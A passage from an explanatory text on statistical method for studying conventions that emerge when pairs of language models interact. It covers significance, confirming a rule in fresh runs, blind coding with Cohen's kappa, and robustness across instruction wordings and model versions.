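| A with B | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| A with A | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| B with B | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |

If the choice of partner made no difference, a split as uneven as 14 to 0 would occur about three times in a million. The intervals also rule out independent accidents, because even if the self-play rates were 17%, the expected rate for the mixed pair would be only about 17%.

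The same 20 runs are too few to settle finer questions, such as whether the rule depends on which model speaks first. If the rule appeared in nine of the ten runs in which A spoke first and five of the ten in which B did, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in seven. Pairs also need more runs than large groups do, because their outcomes are less predictable.

### Finding a rule in one set of runs and confirming it in another

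A person who reads 20 long transcripts will notice some rule that seems distinctive. If they could have noticed any of 100 rules, and each had a 1% chance of looking distinctive by accident, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The three-in-a-million figure holds only if the experimenter chose the rule before seeing the data, so an experimenter who finds a rule by reading the runs needs new runs to confirm it.

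The experimenter should therefore use a first set of runs only to find a rule. They then define the rule, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, settle the number of runs and the analysis, and start a second set from scratch. If the rule appeared in 14 of the first 20 runs, they should expect a somewhat lower figure in the second set, since they picked the rule partly because it appeared often in the first.

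Coders then decide whether each new run contains the rule, without knowing which pairing produced it. Removing the models' names is not enough to hide the pairing, because many models have a recognisable style. One remedy is to give coders a table of who claimed and who yielded each day, plus neutral paraphrases of the proposals. The coders should also see the self-play runs, mixed in at random, and some scripted transcripts already known to contain or lack the rule.

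Two coders working separately allow a check on the definition. Cohen's kappa compares the share of cases on which they agree, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two coders agree on 57 of 60 runs and each finds the rule in 15, chance alone would give agreement on 62.5%, so $\kappa = (0.95-0.625)/0.375$, or about 0.87, which is high. Correcting for chance matters because most runs do not contain the rule, and two careless coders who nearly always answered "no" would also agree nearly all the time.

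A confirmed result still applies only to the conditions of the experiment, so the experimenter learns more from four runs with each of five versions of the instructions than from twenty runs with one version. If the rule appears in 4, 4, 4, 2 and 0 of those runs, the total is again 14, but the experimenter has to explain why the rule never appeared with the last version. Groups in the naming game still favoured particular names after Flint Ashery and colleagues reworded the instructions. Perez and colleagues tried five wordings of each instruction on Llama-3-8B, and the attractors hardly moved.

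The experimenter should also repeat the test with different model versions, starting half the runs with each speaker. If the rule disappears after A's developer updates it, the finding about the old version still stands, but the rule depended on something in that version's training. If the rule appears with three successive versions of A and two of B, the experimenter can describe it as a regular result of pairing a model that favours equality with one that favours urgency. Other researchers could check that claim more easily than one about a single version, because companies often withdraw old versions.
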